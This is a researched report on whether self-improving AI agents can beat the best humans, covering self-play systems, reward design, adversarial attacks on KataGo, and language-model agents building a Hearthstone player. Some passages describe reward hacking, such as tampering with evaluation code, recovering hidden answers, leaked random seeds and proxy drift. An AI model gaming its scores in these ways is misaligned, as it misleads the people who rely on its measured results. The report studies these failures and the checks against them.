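# Can self-improving AI agents surpass the best human performance in games, tool use and science?

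## What the question asks and what would count as a yes

An AI agent takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game, a computer desktop or a research problem, to reach a goal. A self-improving agent repeatedly uses its own attempts to improve its performance. It might play thousands of games against copies of itself and learn from the results, or write some code, time it, and write a faster version. The idea is nearly as old as AI research. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites forerunners including Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used results to change its later play, and I. J. Good's 1966 suggestion that machines might eventually design more capable successors.

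This question became a forecast with a deadline in October 2023, when Benaich (2023) made ten predictions for the following twelve months in *State of AI Report 2023*, an annual survey of the field from the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. One was "Self-improving AI agents crush SOTA in a complex environment", where SOTA means state of the art. The examples given were a "AAA game" (a big-budget commercial video game), tool use and science.

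A year later, Benaich and Chalmers (2024), in *State of AI Report 2024*, graded the prediction "NO" with a one-line explanation: "Not yet, despite promising work on open-endedness, including strong game performance." Open-endedness is research on systems that keep producing new things that an observer can learn from. State of AI Report's running scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, also lists the forecast as a miss.

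It is hard to know how much weight that grade deserves. In the same 2024 report, Benaich and Chalmers wrote that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and rewrites programs that are scored automatically, found solutions to two problems that "surpassed human-designed approaches". That result nearly fits the literal wording of the forecast, but their one-line reason for the grade does not mention it. The publishers grade their own predictions, and State of AI Report (2026) acknowledges that this takes judgment.

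People who tried to bet on the forecast had the same trouble. The creator of a play-money prediction market, *Will Self-improving AI agents crush SOTA in a complex environment*, took "crush" to mean a large advance like AlphaGo or AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that mastered Go, rather than a new best chess program. One trader attributed the price of about 40% to the fact that "no one knows what it means", asked whether "science" meant all of science, and sold after getting no answer. Another cited as evidence a small language model that outperformed GPT-4 after practising with software tools, but that comparison didn't include humans.

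### Whose record

"State of the art" can mean an ordinary person, the best human performer, or the best system that human engineers have built. State of AI (2023) switches between these meanings. It credits Voyager, a Minecraft agent, with beating "prior SOTA", meaning earlier AI agents, but it describes Swift, a drone-racing system, as beating three human champions.

Research on general intelligence usually compares machines with ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. Many well-known results meet roughly this standard but no higher one. AI Impacts' *Capabilities of SOTA AI* lists Agent57, which in 2020 performed above the average human level on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. That result doesn't show how it would have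 compared with the record holders.

Competitive games have world champions to compare AI systems against, but research has no equivalent, so evaluators have to construct a baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, had at least two attempt each task under equal limits on computing and time, and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. This design is reasonable, but the best attempt by two or three experts on a deadline is a much lower bar than the best result ever published in a field.

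The fair benchmark for the best human performance is the higher of two results: the best that people have achieved by doing the task themselves, and the best achieved by a system they designed. Beating the average person is not enough. The engineered system matters where software has long done the task. A new program that beat a chess grandmaster would impress nobody today, because existing chess programs do so routinely. In Minecraft in 2023, by contrast, a program could outperform all other programs and still play worse than a keen teenager. The forecast requires success in only one complex environment, not superintelligence, a term *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

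### The loop and what it changes

The loop itself is simple.

1. The agent proposes an attempt: a game, a proof, a program, an edit to some existing code.
2. A scorer rates it. The scorer is whatever does the rating, such as a game result, a suite of software tests, a proof checker or a human judge.
3. The system keeps the attempt if it beat the previous best, or learns from the attempts that scored well.
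4. The next attempt starts from the improved position.

*Rehearse* (2026) describes a minimal version of the loop for machine-learning research, in which an agent changes a model's training code, runs the training, and keeps the change if the measured result improves. How many times the loop can repeat depends on the time and resources each attempt takes. An agent can make millions of attempts in a simulator, a program that reproduces an environment, but far fewer in a chemistry laboratory. *AREX-2* (2026) estimates total improvement as roughly $\bar{r}\,T^*$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average gain per round and $T^*$ is the number of rounds that still bring a noticeable gain. Total improvement can therefore be small because each round adds little or because noticeable gains stop early.

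Self-improving systems differ in what they improve. Some improve the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. The standard method is reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. It adjusts a policy, the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy for OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. The policy took in the history of observations and output a probability for each possible action. What it learned in training was stored in the weights, so it carried over to every later game.

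Other loops improve the solution to one problem without changing the model. *AREX-2* defines self-improvement this way, as the ability to turn more rounds on a task into a better answer. Such a loop may produce a record-breaking algorithm, but the agent that found it may be no better at the next problem than before.

The third target is the harness, the code that controls a language model's prompts, memory, tools and search, together with the working habits stored there. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of several commercial models and let each model write Python tools, strategy notes and memories between rounds of board games. Each game began with a blank conversation, so any lasting gain had to come through those files.

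Ren and colleagues write an agent at step $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. The agent's actions produce a signal, which an update rule uses to turn $A_t$ into $A_{t+1}$. They count only durable changes to the pair as self-improvement. This excludes a loop that polishes a single proof, which is the central case under the *AREX-2* definition. The 2023 forecast does not settle which definition to use, so a claimed win needs a label for what improved. Recursive self-improvement further requires the improved system to be better at producing the next improvement. Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation alone does not establish this.

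### What makes an environment complex

Berner and colleagues chose Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players fight over a map, because it is hard in ways that chess and Go are not.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a typical game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 |
| Actions available at each decision | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Values in one observation | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
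| Player sees the whole position | yes | yes | no |

Hidden information forces a player to guess what the opponent is doing out of sight. Long games delay the reward, which makes it hard to tell which decisions led to a win. A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes and involves 20,000 decisions. The game's publisher also changes the rules regularly by releasing new versions, and OpenAI's team had to move its AI agent to one of them eight days before the match against the world champions.

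Dota 2 is easy in one respect, though, because everybody agrees on who won. Ren and colleagues note that games offer clear objectives and feedback at scale, while feedback in science is often late, noisy, expensive or only partly automatic. A research problem with few steps can therefore still be harder for a self-improving agent, because step 2 of the loop lacks reliable feedback.

### Four tests for a claimed win

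How much a result counts towards a yes depends on four things: whether the system's own self-improvement loop caused the gain, who the system outperformed, whether the gain held outside the practice material, and how much help people supplied.

A high final score does not show that a self-improvement loop helped. In the harder of the two chess settings that Singh and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol started near 0% and averaged 36.9% over its last rounds. Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% before its first round, so practice contributed only to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The obvious check is to run the agent with and without its accumulated experience. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports such a comparison over 32 research tasks. With experience from the same task, the model Kimi did better on 17 and worse on 10, but the average change was slightly negative.

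Even a clear gain over a frozen copy can overstate the benefit of self-improvement. In a small experiment in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), a learner had to identify a hidden rule by questioning a teacher, while a separate program chose the questions. Lu then changed which inputs came up most often. Averaged over the learning period, the answers were certain for 50% of inputs when the program kept revising itself, and for 9% when it was frozen. But a search that started afresh with the same budget reached 45%, and a simple greedy rule did better than the self-revising program while using fewer resources. Most of the benefit therefore came from searching again, and very little from what the program had inherited. A fair test of self-improvement needs a comparison with a fresh search on the same budget.

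Whether an AI has surpassed the best humans depends on the terms of the contest as well as on whom it beat. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI took care to give their AI player only information that a human could also get, but the AI received all of it at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. They did not think this biased the comparison much. In *TasteVal*, the human experts had the same AI coding assistant as the machines but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Changing that rule might well change the human experts' score.

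The gain also has to hold in a held-out test, on tasks or opponents that the loop never used. Singh and colleagues separately scored practice games, fresh games at the same difficulty, and games against stronger opponents. Gains against the stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. The hardest such test for a game player is to have a large number of real people look for ways to beat it, and OpenAI opened its Dota 2 player to the public for that purpose after the championship match.

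Held-out tests also guard against reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what it was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that the scoring rules allow but the designers never wanted. In the second, the reward is sensible, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. The engineering benchmark *OWE-Bench* (2026) lists concrete forms, including altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers and searching for the private random seeds used to generate test cases. Self-improving agents are especially vulnerable to reward hacking because a loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep a successful cheat. When a model or a person does the judging, Ren and colleagues recommend that one judge guide the improvement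 and a different one report the final result.

Announcements can easily leave out how much humans helped a system. OpenAI Five learned by playing itself, but its developers designed the reward from their own knowledge of the game, scripted the order in which characters bought items, and restricted play to 17 of the 117 characters. Its win over the champions was real, but it isn't evidence that the method would transfer easily to a problem nobody understands yet, because the method needed experts to shape the reward.

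For scientific work, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks autonomy on six levels, from a tool that performs only the calculations people request to a system that picks its own problems and needs no human in the discovery process. The scale measures only independence, so a system in the middle may make an important discovery while one at the top produces trivial or wrong work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses four questions instead of a single scale: who sets the objective, who picks the next experiment, who carries it out and deals with failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It counts human work before and after a run as well as during it. For example, a laboratory robot that ran unattended for a week may have taken months to build and may have needed a chemist afterwards to confirm what it had made.

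## Self-play in games: how it works and whom it has beaten

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. The result of each game serves as the score, and training improves the policy's weights. Self-play programs have beaten the world champions at Dota 2, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and the champion chess and shogi programs of their day. One of the strongest such programs also lost hundreds of Go games to an opponent that most amateurs can beat.

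### AlphaZero's cycle

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go starting from random play, knowing only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes AlphaZero's neural network as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. For a position $s$, the network with weights $\theta$ outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value $v$, which estimates the final result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Training repeats three steps.

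1. **Search.** Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited often. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's first guess because it comes from looking ahead.
2. **Game result.** AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends with a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1.
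3. **Network update.** Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third penalises large weights, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of that penalty. The updated network then guides the next search, which produces better moves for the network to imitate.

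AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, required a new network to beat the best earlier one by a margin of 55% before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and updated a single network continually. David Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner patterns that Go players had refined over many centuries. It then abandoned some of them for variations of its own, which top players now study.

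AlphaZero's main opponents were programs, because chess programs had been ahead of people since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Both programs incorporated years of human expertise, so these wins meet the harder standard of beating the best system that people had designed. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. However, the two ran on very different hardware, which makes the exact margin hard to interpret. In Go, AlphaZero won by a closer score, 60–40, against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days.

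AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games during that time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. Only the method was general, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

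### Self-play with policy gradients

AlphaZero's search relies on both players seeing the whole board. Many games hide information or offer thousands of actions at every step, and most self-play systems for such games use policy gradients instead of that search. The current policy plays both sides, and training then raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

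The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, give its central objective, which training tries to maximise. In simpler notation, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r A,\ \bar{r} A\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

- $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the policy that played the games gave to the action it took.
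- $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the policy now in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the same action in the same situation.
- $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. A ratio of 1 means no change.
- $\bar{r}$ is the same ratio after clipping, which holds it between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.
- $A$, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average play in that situation. It is negative for a bad action.
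- $\epsilon$ limits how much change the objective rewards. In the Generals.io work it was 0.2.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the actions in the batch.

Suppose the old policy attacked 10% of the time in some situation, and attacking worked well. Training raises that probability, but at 12% the ratio reaches 1.2 and the clipped term stops growing, so raising it further on this batch doesn't improve the objective. If attacking worked badly, lowering its probability stops improving the objective at 8%. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If the probability of the good attack has fallen to 5%, the minimum is the unclipped term, so raising the probability still improves the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped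 objective.

Small steps matter because the old policy played the games, and they become less informative as the new policy moves away from it. In self-play, a bad step also changes the opponent. Straka and his co-authors therefore add a bonus for entropy, or randomness, which discourages the policy from settling too early on a few moves.

### StarCraft, Dota and Stratego

Self-play reached big-budget video games in 2019, with considerable human help. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, learned partly from replays of human games. According to Berner and colleagues, its training used statistics from those replays to guide decisions such as the order in which to construct buildings. AlphaStar trained against a league of agents. Some were trained to play well in general, while others, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in particular agents.

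A league guards against cycling through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who learns only to beat their latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A league has a varied pool of opponents, so a player who returns to an old weakness is likely to lose games. AlphaStar reached professional level, which is a lower standard than beating the world champion.

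OpenAI Five used a simpler safeguard, playing against its current policy in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. After ten months of training, it beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 champions, 2–0 in April 2019. The match used the reduced pool of characters, and the agent still relied on scripted decisions and a hand-designed reward.

Two games are a small sample, but in the much larger public trial that followed, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, and without them the win rate is still about 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, for 42 losses in all.

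OpenAI then trained a second agent from scratch with the final design. It used about a fifth as much computation as the first agent and won over 98% of games against it. Much of that reduction came from what the engineers had learned during the first run, so part of the first agent's ten months was time spent on human research.

Stratego is harder in another respect because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game through self-play without search. DeepMind (2022) reported that it had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. That ranking made DeepNash an expert, but not clearly better than the best human players.

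*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) went further with a program called Ataraxos. With hidden information, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs in other situations, and ordinary self-play can cycle or become chaotic. To damp these swings, Ataraxos starts training with large updates and a strong penalty that keeps its play varied, then shrinks both together as training goes on. During a game, a second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible moves from many such guesses.

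Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer had the time and incentive to look for a weakness, because the series lasted three weeks, he earned $100 for each win, and he knew that the program would not adapt to his play. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Training took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars. The main run used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this was about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost. The system used better algorithms and a fast simulator to achieve what the multimillion-dollar DeepNash effort had not.

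### The Generals.io agent

Straka and colleagues used Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players, to test how much of the human help and special machinery a strong player needs. Two players each start with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. They gather armies, spread across the map and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only their own cells and the cells next to them. A turn lasts half a second, and both players move at once.

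The agent started with random weights and trained without human games. Its only reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a game that ran past 2,048 turns. The current policy played against itself, with no league or older opponents. Training took seven days on four Nvidia H200 GPUs.

Training on the full game failed at first, because the two generals start at least 17 steps apart and a random player almost never reaches the other side. The researchers therefore began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the distance in five stages, ending at 17 to 28. The agent moved up a stage once it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random.

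Two additions that took little compute helped. The version that played in public used a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds, which was stronger than the latest weights. Training also used only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many of the discarded moves came from positions where the game was already decided.

The agent played on the public ladder for two months from April 2026, with its weights frozen, on a laptop without a GPU.

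| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Official weekly standings | first in all ten |
| All rated games | 946 wins in 1,147 (82.5%) |
| Humans rated 100 or above | 110 wins in 158 (69.6%) |
| Mithraaaa, widely regarded as the best player ever | 189–67 |
| shimatetsu, the other top-rated human | 32–18 |
| Human.exe, the best bot that does not learn | 13–0 |
| zero v3, the best earlier learning bot | 22–1 |

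The records against the top two players include 15 games from after the two months, with the same weights. The Elo rating system, which chess uses, turns such a record into a rating gap. A player who is $D$ points stronger should win a fraction $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$ of games, so

$$D = 400\log_{10}\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}} = 400\log_{10}\frac{189}{67} \approx 180$$

That is a clear lead over the best human, though Mithraaaa still won about one game in four. The lower 95% bound on the agent's win rate is 68%, or about 130 points. The 32–18 record corresponds to about 100 points, but its lower bound is a 51% win rate, which is barely a lead.

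Ratings for the whole ladder support the same conclusion. Straka and colleagues recalculated them from all 173,776 ranked games in the period, and the agent came first under every method they tried. But when the ratings reflected only each player's last ten or so games, there was a 25% chance that another player was at least as strong as the agent. The half-second clock may also favour a machine, which never misses a turn.

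People still designed the distance curriculum and gave the agent a memory of where it had last seen enemy armies. They did not supply strategy through the reward, but a separate experiment tested how much that would have helped. Agents with extra rewards for army size and land led by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only about 90 after 48. In this game, then, hints from human designers speed up learning but help less as training continues.

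Researchers had long assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradients when players have hidden information, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. The Generals.io result goes against that assumption, because the agent used almost nothing but policy gradients. But Generals.io is only one game, and it is much smaller than StarCraft II or Dota 2.

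### Why a copy makes a good opponent, and what self-play needs

In self-play, an agent plays a copy of itself, which is always equally strong. Each side wins about half of the decided games, so the agent can learn from the results which moves helped. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell which moves were less bad. The copy also improves as fast as the agent does, so the games get harder without anyone having to design the lessons.

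Self-play automatically gives a network stronger opponents as it improves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had to arrange this by hand because they trained a new Go network against a fixed and very strong program. A network with random weights would have lost almost every game, so they started it against early, weak versions of the program and switched to stronger ones as it began to win.

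An equal opponent is not enough if neither player can finish a game, as the Generals.io agent's early failure showed. Self-play adjusts the difficulty of the opponent but not of the task, so the researchers had to make the game easier themselves by moving the generals closer together.

Self-play also needs a fast simulator. Straka and colleagues' agent practised for about 40 billion turns, going by the settings they list. That would take more than 600 years of continuous play on the live site, at half a second per turn. Their simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU.

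The simulator must be exact as well as fast, because an agent that learns slightly wrong rules may rely on moves that fail in the real game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and every cell matched the official game engine on every turn. OpenAI had to adapt its half-trained Dota 2 agent more than twenty times in ten months, partly because the game's publisher kept changing the rules.

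The scorer has to be as dependable as the simulator. The rules of a board game determine the winner unambiguously and with almost no computation, so the agent can rely on the result over millions of games. Language models can also practise on tasks they invent, but then something other than the rules of a game has to score their attempts.

Finally, self-play requires practice that can be restarted as often as necessary. Ataraxos played 163 million practice games against a copy of itself, and the losses harmed nobody. A negotiator or a surgeon can't learn that way. The researchers limit their claims accordingly. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to work where people can build "fast, accurate simulators", and Berner and colleagues have in mind two-team contests that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

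### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest freely downloadable Go program, learned through AlphaZero-style self-play and is far better than any professional. Wang and colleagues tried to beat it with an attacker, the network that needed the series of weaker opponents. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also predict KataGo's replies by querying its network.

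The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

The second attack was much harder to stop. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. With KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, many more than it needs to beat the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the last move.

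The attacker was not a strong player. Human amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

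KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's existing defence, with more training and more hand-made positions. In the second, attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The third replaced the type of neural network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

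| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate (positions searched per move by the defender) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | ring | 65% (4,096) |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "gift", which makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% (512) |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, final attacker of the race | 42% (65,536) |
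| Nine-round arms race | ring, separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | ring | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence made attacks require more compute or succeed less reliably, and more search usually helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row falls to 27% when KataGo searches 65,536 positions per move. Defending against one known attack takes little compute. But every defended program lost often to an attacker trained specifically against it, usually to another version of the ring. People find these versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but the programs' defence against one version did not carry over to the next.

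Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since changing the network design did not help. An agent that practises only against copies of itself learns efficiently because its opponent is equally strong, but it discovers only the mistakes that its copies can exploit. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither will try to build a ring trap, and millions more games may never expose the error.

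### What "superhuman" can mean

A program can surpass the best human players in two senses. The first is that it gets better results than they do when both try to play the game well, which KataGo does easily. The second is that no person can beat it reliably, which has not been true of KataGo since 2022.

The comparison is arguably harsh, because Wang and colleagues used over 2,200 GPU-days to practise against a frozen opponent, and no human champion has ever faced an enemy with unlimited practice games against an exact copy of them. Such a search might find strange weaknesses in people too. But Pelrine won without either the computing power or the copy. A program with frozen weights can also keep losing in the same way for a hundred games, whereas a human professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game.

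The first meaning is the relevant one for this report, because records in chess, running or Stratego have always meant results in normal competition. Self-play has met that standard several times, most convincingly in Stratego and Generals.io, where the agents started from nothing, beat the best human players over many games and needed little expert strategy. The second meaning matters when someone has a reason to hunt for a weakness, as in security or finance.

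A good record against people is weak evidence about that second meaning. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their program found it. Niemeijer's 20 games and Mithraaaa's 256 therefore do little to show that Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent have no similar weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues, or the kind of damping that DeepNash used, may leave fewer weaknesses than plain self-play. Testing that would require training an attacker against each of these players, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

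## Language-model agents that build a game player

Human engineers wrote the simulator, designed the training and looked for bugs in every self-play system that beat a champion. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes AutoTavern, a system in which language-model agents did most of this work for the video game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The agents spent 20 days building a simulator of the game and training a player, TavernAgent, in it. TavernAgent reached the top 100 in one server's public rankings. It probably plays about as well as the best humans there, but the evidence that it plays better is weak.

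### The game

Hearthstone Battlegrounds is a Blizzard game with millions of players. Eight people compete in each match, alternating between shopping and fighting. In the shopping phase, each player spends gold on minions, the creatures that fight for them. The shop, called a tavern, offers a random selection from a pool that all eight players share. Players can also sell minions, pay for new offers or upgrade the tavern to unlock stronger minions. Each player's team of up to seven minions then fights another team automatically, with random targets, and the losing player takes damage. Players drop out when their health runs out, which sets their placement from first to eighth.

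A game lasts about 15 turns and takes about 450 actions per player, far fewer than the 20,000 decisions in a Dota 2 match. But shops and fights are random, the opponents' current teams are hidden, and the only reward comes at the end. The game also has 978 minions, heroes, spells and other objects whose effects interact, and Blizzard changes them with every update. Nobody had a simulator that reproduced the whole game, so an AI player had nowhere to practise.

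### One round of AutoTavern

AutoTavern gives separate jobs to six long-running agents. A research lead chooses the next problem, and the other five look after the simulator, the training, the opponents, the evaluation and the connection to the live game. They run on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights stay fixed.

The agents communicate only through a shared memory. It holds numbered findings, rulings on the game's rules, a register of experiments and a list of lessons that every agent loads at the start of a session. An agent that overturns an old finding adds a new entry pointing back to it, so later agents can see both the mistake and the correction.

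A round goes as follows.

1. The agents read the memory, the latest test results and the latest live games.
2. They trace the player's biggest weakness to a cause, such as a wrong rule in the simulator or unrealistic opponents.
3. The agent responsible for that area builds a fix and tests it.
4. The training agent trains the player further.
5. The evaluation agent compares the new version with the old one and releases it only if it is better.
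6. The released version plays on the live ladder, and the agents replay its games in the simulator to find where the two disagree.
7. The agents record what they found, and turn mistakes in their own methods into new lessons or checks.

The live games matter because they measure the player's real strength, $J(\pi)$, which is the average placement of the policy $\pi$ on the live ladder. These games are slow and few, so between them the agents rely on a substitute, $\hat{J}(\pi; E, O, X)$, which depends on the simulator $E$, the simulated opponents $O$ and the test games, or exams, $X$. Ma and Wang use the term proxy drift for what happens when $\hat{J}$ improves but $J$ does not, because the policy exploits an error in $E$ or $O$. This is a form of reward hacking. The other danger is a false finding, when the agents mistake noise or leaked information for a result and build on it.

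Five checks, which Ma and Wang call gates, guard against these problems:

- New code must pass the full set of software tests.
- A player runs only with the simulator version it trained in.
- Comparisons between players use one simulator version and several random seeds, the numbers that fix the luck in a game.
- A new version must repeat its gain on seeds that played no part in its selection.
- Released versions play real people, and the agents replay those games in the simulator.

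Live games led to 184 fixes. Of these, 73 corrected how the software described a game position to the player, 51 repaired the program that connected the player to the live game, 46 corrected rules and card data, and 14 made the simulated opponents or exams more realistic.

### What 20 days produced

The simulator, TavernGym, contains all 978 game objects in about 63,000 lines of code. One processor core can run 190 to 280 complete games per second. TavernAgent is a small neural network with 18 million parameters that learns through PPO, as the Generals.io agent does.

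TavernAgent trains against seven simulated opponents rather than through self-play. Each turn, these opponents bring ready-made teams from a library. The agents first built this library from statistics on top human players, then adjusted it to match the opponents that TavernAgent met on the live ladder. This shortcut is reasonable because players affect each other mainly through the automatic fights. Adjusting the library produced the largest single gain. With the same starting point and training budget, TavernAgent came first in 27.2% of test games after training against the adjusted library, compared with 20.9% after training against the unadjusted one.

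The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and released 23 versions. Ma and Wang retested all 23 in one version of the simulator. They also had eight of them play against each other in the same games, where an average player would win 12.5% of the games.

| Version | Day released | Average placement | First place | Top four | First place against other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.40 | 1.9% | 83.4% | 0.6% |
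| 11 | 10 | 2.83 | 18.5% | 85.5% | 9.4% |
| 23 | 18 | 2.33 | 41.5% | 89.0% | 26.2% |

The rise in first-place finishes from 1.9% to 41.5% overstates the overall improvement. The first version already finished in the top four in 83% of games. From day 6, training aimed specifically at first place, which probably accounts for some of the rise. Still, the average placement improved by a full place, and the final version won twice an equal share of games against its predecessors.

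These results show that the player improved. Ma and Wang also claim that the agents improved their own research process, because four of the six errors they describe led to a new gate or a standing rule. That is plausible, but they report no run without the lessons, so it is unclear how much the lessons helped. The search for improvements also took a lot of compute. The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, and only a tenth of that went to training the 23 released versions.

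### Errors that looked like progress

The largest false gain came from a search method. The agents let the player copy the current game, try different moves in the copies and choose the move that worked best. This seemed to raise the first-place rate by 23.6 percentage points. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the player could see the actual upcoming shops and fight results. When the agents gave each copy fresh random numbers, the gain disappeared (−0.65 ± 1.14 points).

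A subtler error was the winner's curse, in which the highest scorer among many candidates looks better than it is because it was also lucky. If an agent tests 20 equally good snapshots of a player, and luck typically moves each score by 0.7 points, the top score will be about 1.3 points too high. In AutoTavern, the chosen snapshots gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used for selection but lost 0.7 points on new ones. That error led to the rule that a new version must repeat its gain on fresh seeds.

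Version 10 passed its tests, finishing first in 24.2% of simulated games, nearly double its predecessor's 12.8%. But its live ladder rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Technical failures affected 18 of those games, so poor play explained only part of the drop. The agents also found a weakness in the early and middle game that the tests had missed. They paused live play, fixed both problems and retrained, and the rating began to rise again with version 11.

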